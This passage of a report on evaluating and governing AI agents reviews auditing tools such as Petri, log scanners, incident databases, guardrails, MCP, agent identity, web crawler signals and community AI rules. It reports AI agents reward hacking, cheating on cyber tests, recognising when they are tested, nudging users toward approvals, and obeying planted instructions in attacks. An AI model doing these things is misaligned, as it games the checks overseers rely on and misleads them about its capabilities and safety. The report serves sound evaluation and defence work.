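In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues showed in *Audit tools of the trade* how much Petri's results depend on what the auditor receives. They measured reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran each of four auditor-target pairings about 20 times per condition.

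When the auditor had a real codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings scored near the bottom of the scale with or without it. When the auditor had records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditors apparently learned more from a description of the trick than from records of the target's past behaviour.

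Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change in reward hacking when they supplied real resources. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and neither shows which rate is the true one. Petri is therefore better suited to finding problems than to measuring how common they are. For example, a regulator could not sensibly require a Petri score below 3, because a different set-up could change whether the same model passes.

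Slater and colleagues also tried to study resistance to shutdown, but dropped the topic after pilot runs because the behavior hardly ever occurred. Either the models rarely resist or the auditor was not good at provoking resistance, and it is impossible to tell which from the pilot runs.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, put Petri and their own tool, SimpleAudit, through the same three checks. They tested SimpleAudit on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios:

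- **Does it detect a known difference?** They compared safe models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests they had removed. With reliable auditors and judges, a safe run outscored an altered one in 89 to 100 per cent of pairs.
- **Does the score mainly reflect the tested model?** The tested model had the largest influence on the score. The auditor and the judge each had about half as much.
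- **Is it stable?** For safe models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this is partly automatic, because the average includes the same runs.

Petri passed the same checks. Both tools therefore respond to real differences between models, but they could still rank a pair of models differently. Results also depend on the judge model. The smallest judge rated 44 per cent of severe failures as minor or as passes, while the two larger local judges did so about 10 per cent of the time. When Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two models that a Norwegian public agency might buy, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. A buyer should therefore look at the categories that matter for its own use and read the worst transcripts itself.

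### Searching long records of agent behaviour

Evaluators can't tell from a score why an agent failed, or whether it succeeded by cheating. The UK institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests in July 2026, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Finding such problems requires reading the agent's logs, and a single log can run to hundreds of pages. Inspect Scout runs "scanners" that search thousands of transcripts for a pattern. Some scanners look for fixed words, and others use a language model to classify what happened.

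*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. The researchers read some transcripts and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous", so its score understated what it could do. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models phrased them differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first this grader sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so they had to clarify its instructions.

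Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a scanner against human labels, including on transcripts it did not flag. Suppose a scanner for refusals flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts and a reviewer confirms 30 of them. If she also reads 100 of the 960 unflagged transcripts and finds two refusals, the scanner has probably missed about 19 in total, so it would have caught only 30 of roughly 49.

By reading logs, researchers have found at least one problem that a test's makers had missed. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, was already in use when researchers discovered that its error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

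The same tools work outside the laboratory. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation lists Claude Code and several commercial logging services among the sources the tool can read. The invoice company could scan last month's sessions for payments to newly changed accounts, or for tool calls made after someone told the agent to stop.

### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect failures that have already happened. The best-known ones define an entry differently, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew very different numbers of entries from them:

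| Database | What it records | Entries in the study |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses involving an AI system | 1,200 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one, from world news | 7,027 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,478 |

Adding these numbers would count some incidents more than once, because the study did not remove duplicates across databases. A rising count can also mean that journalists are paying more attention to AI.

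The invoice company can learn from these databases that fraudsters have fooled other firms' agents, but usually not which safeguard failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions, and lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is meant to fill part of this gap by requiring each entry to describe how the agent's actions led to the failure. Its makers use the entries to design new test scenarios, so companies can test their agents for failures that happened elsewhere.

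### What outsiders still cannot see

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, but outsiders who want to test a hosted one depend on the company that runs it. Slater and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, but it refused too often. OpenAI's systems also flagged some of the team's tests of harmful requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor in them. Safeguards that protect the public can therefore hinder outside testers unless the developer grants them an exemption.

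Outsiders cannaccess a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, unless the company lets them. The same applies to logs of real use, which contain customers' data and trade secrets. It is up to legislators to decide whether auditors should have a legal right to either.

Better access would not stop models from recognising tests. In April 2026 the UK institute reported on an OpenClaw agent it had sandboxed on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its operators was. Such an agent could probably also tell that it was being tested.

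### Should tests be public?

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes and check a developer's results. It also spreads the cost of tools such as Inspect, which a small public agency could not build. Even Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests, has struggled for money. Arcadia Impact, which then ran it, appealed in 2025 for $50,000 to keep it going. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the project relied on volunteers, who worked in groups of five to ten engineers, each group lasting five weeks under one manager.

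The objection to publishing tests is that developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the tests and their answers. Suppose a model would get half the questions right unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Its score rises from 50 to 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) without any gain in ability. Developers can also deliberately train models on scenarios similar to those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that this improved Claude's results on the tests but not in separate audits. With shutdown tests, a model could learn to stop only when a situation resembles the published test.

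Projects deal with the risk of tests leaking in different ways. The UK institute publishes its framework but has kept some tests private, including a set of 71 hacking exercises. This protects the answers, but outsiders have to trust the institute's results. Petri's seeds are public, but its auditor generates new details each time, so memorising one transcript does not help much. However, no two runs are alike, so a second group cannot repeat an audit exactly. SimpleAudit lets each organisation write its own scenarios and run them on its own computers, though scores from different sets are not comparable. *Position* (2026) proposes that every published score carry an expiry date, which would limit how long people rely on a test that may have leaked.

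It makes sense to keep two versions of an important test, a public one that others can repeat and a secret one that is less likely to end up in training data. The invoice company could publish half of its forged invoices and keep the other half private. If a new model did much better on the published half, the company would have reason to suspect that those invoices, or similar ones, were in the model's training data.

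## Shared software and protocols for controlling AI agents

The invoice company can test how its own agent behaves, but the agent also acts at the bank, the email provider and the suppliers' websites. Each of these services must recognise the agent, decide what it may do there and know whom to contact if something goes wrong. If every agent needed a separate arrangement with every service, a company with five agents using twenty services would have a hundred arrangements to maintain. With a common format, each agent and each service would need to support only that format, for a total of 25 implementations.

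Some parts of this common layer are much further along than others. Companies already share rule engines and a protocol for connecting agents to tools. But hardly any agents carry an identity that outsiders can check, and AI companies can choose whether to follow the signals that websites send them.

### Checking an action before it runs

A guardrail can check an agent's action with either a rule engine, which compares the request with conditions that people wrote, or a guardrail model, an AI model that classifies text or actions as acceptable or unacceptable. A rule engine always gives the same result for the same request, but it catches only what its authors described. A guardrail model can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, but nobody can tell in advance which requests it will misjudge.

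In simplified form, a rule about deleting records might look like this:

```
when:      tool is delete_records, and more than 20 records today
then:      ask the records manager
no answer: refuse after 60 minutes
```

The word "today" matters. Without it, an agent could delete 340 records in 17 batches of 20 and never trigger the rule.

Many companies write such checks into each agent's code. Galileo's *Announcing Agent Control* explains that with fifty agents from many teams, one policy change becomes fifty engineering jobs. Galileo sells software for monitoring agents, and its open-source project Agent Control keeps the rules in one place, so a company can change a rule for all its agents at once. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, supports the project, and Cisco has connected its commercial guardrails to it, according to Galileo's *Securing the Agentic Future*. These announcements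 are evidence that the products exist and work together, but not that they catch many problems.

Strands also offers a gentler check called steering, in which software returns a faulty response to the model with a correction and lets it try again. This allows the work to continue, but the model may not follow the correction, so Strands recommends adding fixed access rules where requests reach the tools.

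Users can also write rules. Feng and colleagues argue that this makes oversight more flexible than one policy from the developer. They caution that the software has to detect malicious rules, such as one that disables the agent's built-in safeguards, and that an agent may learn to nudge its user towards approving requests.

In 2025, Meta tested LlamaFirewall, its open-source set of guardrails, on office-style tasks containing planted instructions meant to divert an agent. The attacks succeeded about 18 per cent of the time without the guardrails and less than 2 per cent with them. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks with the guardrails, about 43 per cent instead of 48. The test may overstate how well the guardrails work, because a determined attacker is not limited to a fixed set of attacks. Because the guardrails are open source, attackers can practise against them in private, but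 researchers can also use that access to find and repair weaknesses.

### How the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is the most common way to connect agents to tools. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 prominent agents they studied supported it at the end of 2025. Only six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents pass work to one another, and all six were business platforms.

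To let agents use a service, its provider runs an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools, what each one does and what inputs it takes. The harness gives this list to the model. When the model returns a tool call, the harness sends it to the server, which carries out the action and returns the result. The provider of an accounting service can therefore write one server instead of a separate plug-in for every agent. Because the calls all have the same format, a company can also put one rule engine in front of all its servers. The rule engine covers only the calls that go through MCP, and Staufer and colleagues note that developers often promote their own connectors instead.

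Under the protocol's 2025 specification, the harness should get the user's consent before it calls a tool, and a person should be able to refuse any call. A server can label a tool as destructive, but the harness should ignore the label unless it trusts the server. An access key works at only one server, so a key for the calendar can't be used at the bank. However, access keys are optional, and the protocol cannot enforce consent, so a harness that never asks for it can still exchange valid messages.

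MCP also has a message for cancelling a request in progress. The server should stop when it receives the message, but may continue if it cannot cancel the work. An operator who cancels a large deletion partway through therefore has to check which records are left.

### One request from start to finish

Vendors call the software that makes these decisions a control plane. Preloop's *The AI Agent Control Plane in 2026* defines it as the layer between agents and the systems they act on. Suppose the invoice company has one, and its agent has classified 340 supplier records as out of date. The agent has no key that lets it delete anything.

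1. The model returns a tool call with the 340 record numbers. The harness sends the request to the rule engine, along with the agent's identity.
2. The engine finds that the request exceeds 20 deletions in a day and holds it. If the engine were offline, the harness would fail closed and hold the request itself.
3. The engine asks the records manager, Ana Ruiz, whom the rule names along with a deputy. She sees the full list, the date of the last payment to each supplier and whether a backup exists. Twelve of the suppliers are in a dispute with the company, so she approves the deletion of only the other 328.
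4. The engine logs the request, the version of the rule, her name, her decision and the time. The agent cannot edit this log.
5. The company's identity service issues a key that works only at the records service, only for deleting those 328 records, and only for ten minutes. If she had refused everything, it would have issued no key, and the agent would have received her reason.
6. The records service checks the key, moves the records to a recovery folder and reports the result to the log.

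The fifth step provides most of the protection, because without a key the agent cannot get around the rule engine and Ms Ruiz by another route. The third step depends on her attention, and the experiment with the software testers suggests that she would approve many requests she shouldn't. The log at least lets the company find out how often this happens, and the recovery folder gives it time to correct the mistakes.

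### Tying an agent to a responsible party

The records service accepts keys from its own company, but a website that has never dealt with the company needs other evidence of who is behind the agent. Programs usually send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove who is behind the agent. A developer can also publish the internet addresses its agents use, which are harder to fake. The strongest evidence is a digital signature. The developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the developer has published.

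Few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined offered such evidence:

| What the public documentation showed | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A stable user-agent string and published addresses | 7 |
| A browser's user-agent string and home or local addresses, like a human visitor's | 6 |
| A signature on every request | 1 |
| No standard practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |

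Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A signature lets a website confirm that a request came from that product, but doesn't show which user set the task. Only OpenAI can look up the account. To be useful in an emergency, an agent's ID would have to identify both the developer and the company or person using the agent, and include a contact available at any hour.

Some developers do not want their agents to be identifiable. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. Shops do not ask a customer's human assistant for identification, but an agent can visit far more shops in an hour than a human can. The commercial dispute is about what happens after identification, because a shop that can recognise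 an agent can also refuse to serve it.

### Revoking one identity at several services

If several services accept the same identity, the company can stop its agent at all of them by revoking it once. Suppose the IT department revokes the invoice agent's identity at 14:00. How soon the agent loses access depends on how each service checks:

| Service | How it checks the agent | When the agent loses access |
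|---|---|---|
| Bank | Asks the identity service before every payment | At the next payment |
| Accounting service | Waits for a notice from the identity service | Within seconds, if the notice arrives |
| Email provider | Accepts a pass that lasts ten minutes | By 14:10 |
| Supplier's website | Accepts an ordinary password | When somebody changes the password |

Asking the identity service every time is the quickest way to stop an agent, but if the service failed, the bank would have to either refuse every agent or admit every agent. The ten-minute pass keeps working through a short fault, but stopping an agent takes longer. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common standards for logging in, completed a standard for the notices in 2025.

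Within one operator's platform, this already exists as a product. The documentation for Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a kill switch that cuts an agent off from its model providers, its MCP servers and other agents, either by hand or through an automatic policy. Between companies, every service has to agree beforehand on several things:

- which identity services it trusts
- the format of an identity and of a notice that revokes it
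- how long it may go on accepting an agent after the notice
- whether revocation also ends open sessions, queued payments and the work of subagents
- who may revoke an identity, and how a wrongly blocked agent regains access

Each service also has to refuse or restrict agents that have no identity, because otherwise a revoked agent could return as an anonymous visitor. This is the hardest condition to meet, since 29 of the 30 agents in the index were unsigned at the end of 2025, and a website that refused unsigned agents would have lost them all. Websites gain little from checking signatures until most agents have them, and developers gain little from signing until websites check. Banks can probably start checking first, since they already refuse customers they can't identify.

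### What a website can ask of AI companies

Most websites have no agreement with the companies whose programs visit them. For decades they have used robots.txt, a public text file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. The file is only a request, so a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can ignore it.

The file was designed to control access to pages, but many publishers now care about how the text is used afterwards. A newspaper may want search engines to list its articles but not want AI companies to train models on them. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences to let websites make this distinction.

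The group expected to deliver its specifications by September 2025. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the response to the group's final call for comments that month was not what the chairs had anticipated. According to notes from a later IETF meeting, the group had removed disputed terms about search and AI output from the drafts and was still not building any means of enforcement.

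By August 2026 a definition of search was back. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two kinds of use:

- **AI training** means using a file to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content.
- **Search** means selecting files and directing users to them, with a link to the original. It does not include writing summaries.

A website can state that it allows or disallows each use, or it can state no preference. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies, although a contract can override both. A newspaper can therefore disallow training in general and still license its archive to one AI company. Under the draft, preferences "are not a security mechanism," and AI companies have no duty to follow them.

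On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal for training alone. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses the existing format of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes this example, which refuses training on everything except the press kit:

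```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

With the signal, website owners would no longer have to track the name of every company's crawler. By the end of October, none of the four companies had said it was reading the signal. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Anthropic has begun work but has not given a date. The signal also cannot remove a page from a model that has already learned from it.

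Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone may submit such a proposal to the IETF and that the working group had not yet considered this one. It may still become the standard in practice, because the companies behind it dominate search and AI. She criticises the proposal for having no matching signal for search and for not settling the use of pages in AI answers, which the working group is still debating. Google will also apply the training signal to the web pages that its Gemini assistant draws on for answers, so a newspaper that uses the signal to refuse training will disappear from those answers too, though its position in ordinary search results will not change.

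### How many sites use the signals, and how many bots comply

AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 of the most popular websites in November and could read the robots.txt file of 6,368. Of these, 16.8 per cent blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, while 6.7 per cent blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Website owners evidently distinguish between training and search.

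AnswerIndex originally reported that 25.2 per cent of sites blocked GPTBot. It counted 715 sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler, but the IETF's standard allows a crawler to treat a denied file as no restriction. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Zyte, which sells tools for collecting web data, reports that a much higher share, nearly 40 per cent of top sites, block AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Some of the gap may arise because Zyte's figure covers AI crawlers in general, while AnswerIndex's covers one crawler at a time.

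*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a comparison by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites restrict AI agents far more often than misinformation sites do. If AI companies obey these restrictions, misinformation will make up a larger share of their models' training data, unless the companies license content from reputable sites or filter out the misinformation.

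Measurements of compliance differ even more. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, found that 13.3 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent half a year earlier. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports a later TollBit figure of about 30 per cent. But *The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents, which sells automatic robots.txt files, put compliance at 98.5 per cent across more than 5,000 websites in 2026.

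Part of the difference is that Known Agents counts all bots, and only 28 per cent of its bot traffic is related to AI. But even if AI bots had committed every violation, they would have broken the rules in about 5 per cent of their visits (1.5 ÷ 28), still far below TollBit's figures. The two companies also monitor different websites, and TollBit's customers are publishers, whose pages AI companies particularly want.

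An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control the rules. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers put four versions of the file on one busy website for two weeks each. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Their average compliance score was 0.62 when the file set a 30-second wait between pages, 0.31 when it barred them from most of the site and 0.26 when it barred them from all of it. Under the complete ban, crawlers collecting AI training data scored 0.77 and AI search crawlers 0.35. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, scored 0.01.

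These scores understate compliance with the complete ban. The researchers calculated the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, so a bot that obeyed by never returning added nothing to the score. But 15 of the 47 bots never opened the file while the ban was in place, so its wording could not have influenced them.

AI companies and websites also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when a user asks ChatGPT about it, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in the file. TollBit, which collected the data, counts every such visit as a bypass. According to *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI's documentation states that the file may not apply to this program. One can argue for OpenAI's position because a person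 chose to open the page, or against it because the site's owner named the program in the file and so plainly meant to keep it out. A common vocabulary would clarify this disagreement but not resolve it.

Website owners can have their servers refuse AI bots rather than just ask them to stay away. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen by 336 per cent in a year. Blocking depends on recognising the bot, so it is least effective against agents that look like human visitors.

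### Who maintains the tools, and who pays

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that publishes free safety software for online platforms. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched it in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). It initially aimed to help platforms find and report child sexual abuse material.

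ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* presents its two main tools, Osprey and Coop. Osprey is a rule engine that detects abuse as it happens, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop is a workspace where people review the cases that software flags. A platform could use both against agents that misbehave on it, since agents act through accounts as people do, though neither tool was built to supervise a company's own agents. ROOST planned a "shadow mode" for Osprey in 2026, which would show what a new rule would block before the rule takes effect. The invoice company could test its own rules this way and find out that a limit of 20 deletions would interrupt its staff 40 times a day.

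Discord built Osprey and donated it. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from Cove, a start-up, with philanthropic funding and free legal work, and released it as open source. ROOST reports that one unnamed organisation, which runs Coop on its own servers, estimates that its yearly costs for safety tools fell by about 95 per cent. The software is free, but organisations still need staff to run it.

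Larger firms can also buy the makers of open tools. The security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs, which makes open-source guardrails for agents, in 2025. Protect AI bought the maker of LLM Guard, another open guardrail, in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI the following year. A buyer cannot take back code already public under an open licence, but it can stop updating the free version or put new features only in a paid one. Missing updates matter more for guardrails than for most software, because attackers keep changing their methods. However, without a buyer, a small team may have no money to maintain its project.

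Foundations offer some protection against this. Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so no single company owns the protocol, but the companies that use it still supply much of the money and engineering. Companies also contribute to web standards. Cooper notes that staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all been active in the IETF's working group. Their involvement makes the companies more likely to adopt the resulting standard, which is also less likely to burden them much.

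### One repair for everyone, or one flaw for everyone

Repairs spread quickly through shared tools. If a thousand companies use the same guardrail and a researcher finds a flaw in it, one update can protect all of them once they install it. A common protocol also makes it easier to switch suppliers. A company whose tools all use MCP can replace the model behind its agent without rebuilding every connection, which makes the company more willing to shut down a faulty agent.

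A flaw in a shared tool exposes all its users at the same time. Suppose a guardrail has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If 1,000 companies all use it, 100 of them are exposed on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 are exposed together. If the companies are divided equally among ten unrelated guardrails with the same chance of a flaw, the average is still 100, but the chance that even half of them are exposed is only about one in 600. However, the chance that at least one guardrail has a serious flaw rises from 10 to 65 per cent, and ten teams have to look for flaws instead of one.

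Variety in control software matters more where simultaneous failures do extra harm, as with banks or hospitals that depend on one another. A small company is probably safer with one popular tool that many people inspect. Companies can also share a format for rules without sharing a program. Several independent rule engines could read the same rules, much as different browsers read the same web pages.

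Whoever issues identities to agents can also exclude people. If websites admitted only agents with identities from a few approved issuers, a new developer would need those issuers' consent to compete. A government could also press the issuers to cut off a critic's agent everywhere at once, using the same power that lets them stop a dangerous agent at every service. Having several issuers, published reasons for each revocation and a quick appeal would limit the abuse, though an appeal should not restore access to the bank while the payments are still under investigation.

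Identifying agents can also expose what their users do. If a person's agent presents the same identifier to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a dating site, the three can combine their records. The issuer could instead create a different identifier for each service and keep a list that connects them. It could still revoke all the identifiers, but the list would show every service the agent had used, which thieves and investigators would want to know. A more private design would give the agent short-lived passes without recording where it uses them, and the issuer would stop the agent by not renewing them.

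Services can reduce the conflict by asking for identification only where an agent can do damage. An agent could read a public web page anonymously, but it would have to show which company is responsible for it before moving money or deleting a record.

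## How communities set and enforce rules on AI use

Rule engines and agent identities can enforce a rule, but people first have to agree on one. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share something they could use up, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. Five features of the lasting ones work well as questions about a community's rules on AI:

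- Is it clear who may use the resource?
- Can the people who live under the rules change them?
- Does somebody check that members keep the rules?
- Do penalties start small and grow with repeated offences?
- Can members settle disputes quickly and cheaply?

In Valencia, for example, farmers take quarrels over irrigation water to a court that meets every Thursday and usually decides on the spot.

The scarce resource for the communities in this section is reviewers' time. A volunteer may need an hour to check an encyclopedia article that a language model can write in a minute. Ostrom's groups were mostly small, and their members knew one another. Online communities deal with strangers, so her findings can't predict which of their rules will last.

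### Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles

On 24 November 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that, as quoted by Willison (2025), only ruled out using language models to write new articles from scratch. They accepted a broader rule on 20 March 2026 because reports of AI-related problems were overwhelming them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to write or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may take a model's suggestions for improving their own writing and use a model to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia.

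The editors who do the checking made this rule. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, and *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* (Information Age) gives the vote as 40 to 2. Those who took part are a tiny fraction of the people who edit the site. The German-language edition separately adopted a comprehensive ban, backed by almost two thirds of participants, according to *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* (heise online).

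Since 2023, volunteers in Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup have looked for machine-written text. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes what they found in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French sources it cited were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. A reviewer can spot an invented source with a quick search, but has to open and read a real one to find that it doesn't support the text.

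Penalties build up gradually, much as in Ostrom's cases. The volunteers' guide advises them to talk to the editor first and explain the rules. They can take cases they can't resolve to a public noticeboard. Administrators can quickly delete a page that has clear signs of machine generation, but not on a detector's score alone. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a passage saying that writing style isn't enough to justify sanctions either, since some people write like language models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that repeated misuse can lead to a temporary suspension and then a permanent ban, which the editor can appeal.

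The exception for translation has let errors into Wikipedia. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation called OKA, which told its contractors to paste articles into popular chatbots and check what the chatbot had changed, but errors still got through. A permitted use can do as much damage as a forbidden one if the human review is poor.

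These reports explain how enforcement works, but they don't measure whether the share of machine-written text has fallen since the ban.

### What open-source projects ban, label and limit

Open-source software projects usually let anybody propose a change, called a pull request, which maintainers then review. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for rules on AI in the 2,000 most popular active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found them in 245, or about 12 per cent. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 policies.

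Most of these communities have not closed their doors to AI. Of the policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it. But 67.3 per cent require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it, and 48.8 per cent require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code: 27.8 per cent of policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and only 13.9 per cent permit them. The details vary widely:

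| Project | Rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Zig | No AI-generated code or prose |
| Deno | AI is allowed, but maintainers reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use |
| Vitest | Maintainers label fully automated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a person responds |
| Kilo Code | No more than three open pull requests per contributor |
| PocketBase | Only existing collaborators may open pull requests, as a temporary measure |
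| Ghostty | People who submit bad AI work go on a public list and can't contribute again |

PocketBase answered Ostrom's question about membership by making the group smaller, which protects the maintainers' time but also shuts out newcomers who would have done good work. Being put on Ghostty's list is much harsher than the small first penalties Ostrom found. Ghostty's maintainers invite other projects to use the list, so other communities could act on one project's judgement of a person without hearing that person's side.

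Contributors also have to learn different rules for each project. RustPython asks them to name the AI tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by", while the maintainers of Requests tell them to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel project recently stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving AI companies free advertising.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures in the policies. The most common, with 91, is closing poor pull requests with little or no review. Another 39 involve banning users, and 26 involve refusing autonomous agents. These counts come from written policies, so they don't show how often maintainers use the measures or whether they work. The researchers also say it is unclear whether such measures drive away legitimate contributors.

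An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), found that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. The later figure is higher, but the samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that projects are becoming more permissive. Maintainers are still experimenting. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised half of the 92.

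### A conference that asks authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has the same shortage of reviewers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, STOC says that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Its committee of 99 researchers debated the problem and voted for a set of experimental rules:

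- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors' names and papers are public.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose how.

Committee members can also submit papers, so the rules they made apply to them too. Authors who need an exception can email the committee's chair. Settling disputes this way takes very little effort, but it leaves the decision to one person.

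STOC's instructions require a 20 to 30 minute video for each paper by 16 November 2026, and a paper without one by then counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. If the committee divided the videos equally, each member would need about seven hours to watch their share once. A video is good evidence that an author can explain the work, but weaker evidence that they understand it, since AI may help prepare the talk and nobody asks questions. The video requirement could also count against a capable researcher who speaks badly on camera.

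The public list of STOC submissions showed 1,665 papers before the video deadline, about twice the usual number. Some may since have dropped out for lack of a video. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. One year of data can't show how many papers would have arrived without the rules. Even with them, STOC appears to have grown more than two other theory conferences that had already closed their submissions, which grew by 50 and 66 per cent.

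The cap on submissions could not have prevented this, because it limits how many papers each author can submit, not the total. If every paper had three authors, 1,665 papers would have 4,995 author slots, and 999 people could fill them without anyone exceeding the limit of five. The cap does stop one person from using an AI system to submit fifty papers.

### Whether rules can work when detection is unreliable

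A ban on AI-written text seems pointless if nobody can reliably recognise the text. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports new Wikipedia contributors, used a detector called Pangram to check 3,078 articles from its programmes. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them and describes the tool as highly accurate on Wikipedia text. But if Pangram wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written articles, about 29 of the 178 flagged articles, or roughly one in six, would have been written by people.

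Communities can avoid much of the difficulty of proving where a text came from by judging something they can check. Wikipedia's volunteers compare a claim with its source and must remove it if it is false, whoever wrote it. Software maintainers can ask a contributor to explain a change. These checks still take a reviewer's time.

Disclosure is harder to enforce because authors who disclose their use of AI can be worse off than those who hide it. Suppose a paper has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance if its author discloses the use of AI, and a 60 per cent chance if the author hides it and isn't caught. If the conference catches and rejects one hidden case in ten, hiding still gives a 54 per cent chance (0.9 × 60). To make disclosure the better choice, the conference has to treat disclosed work more fairly, catch more hidden cases or add a larger penalty, such as a ban from the following year's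 conference.

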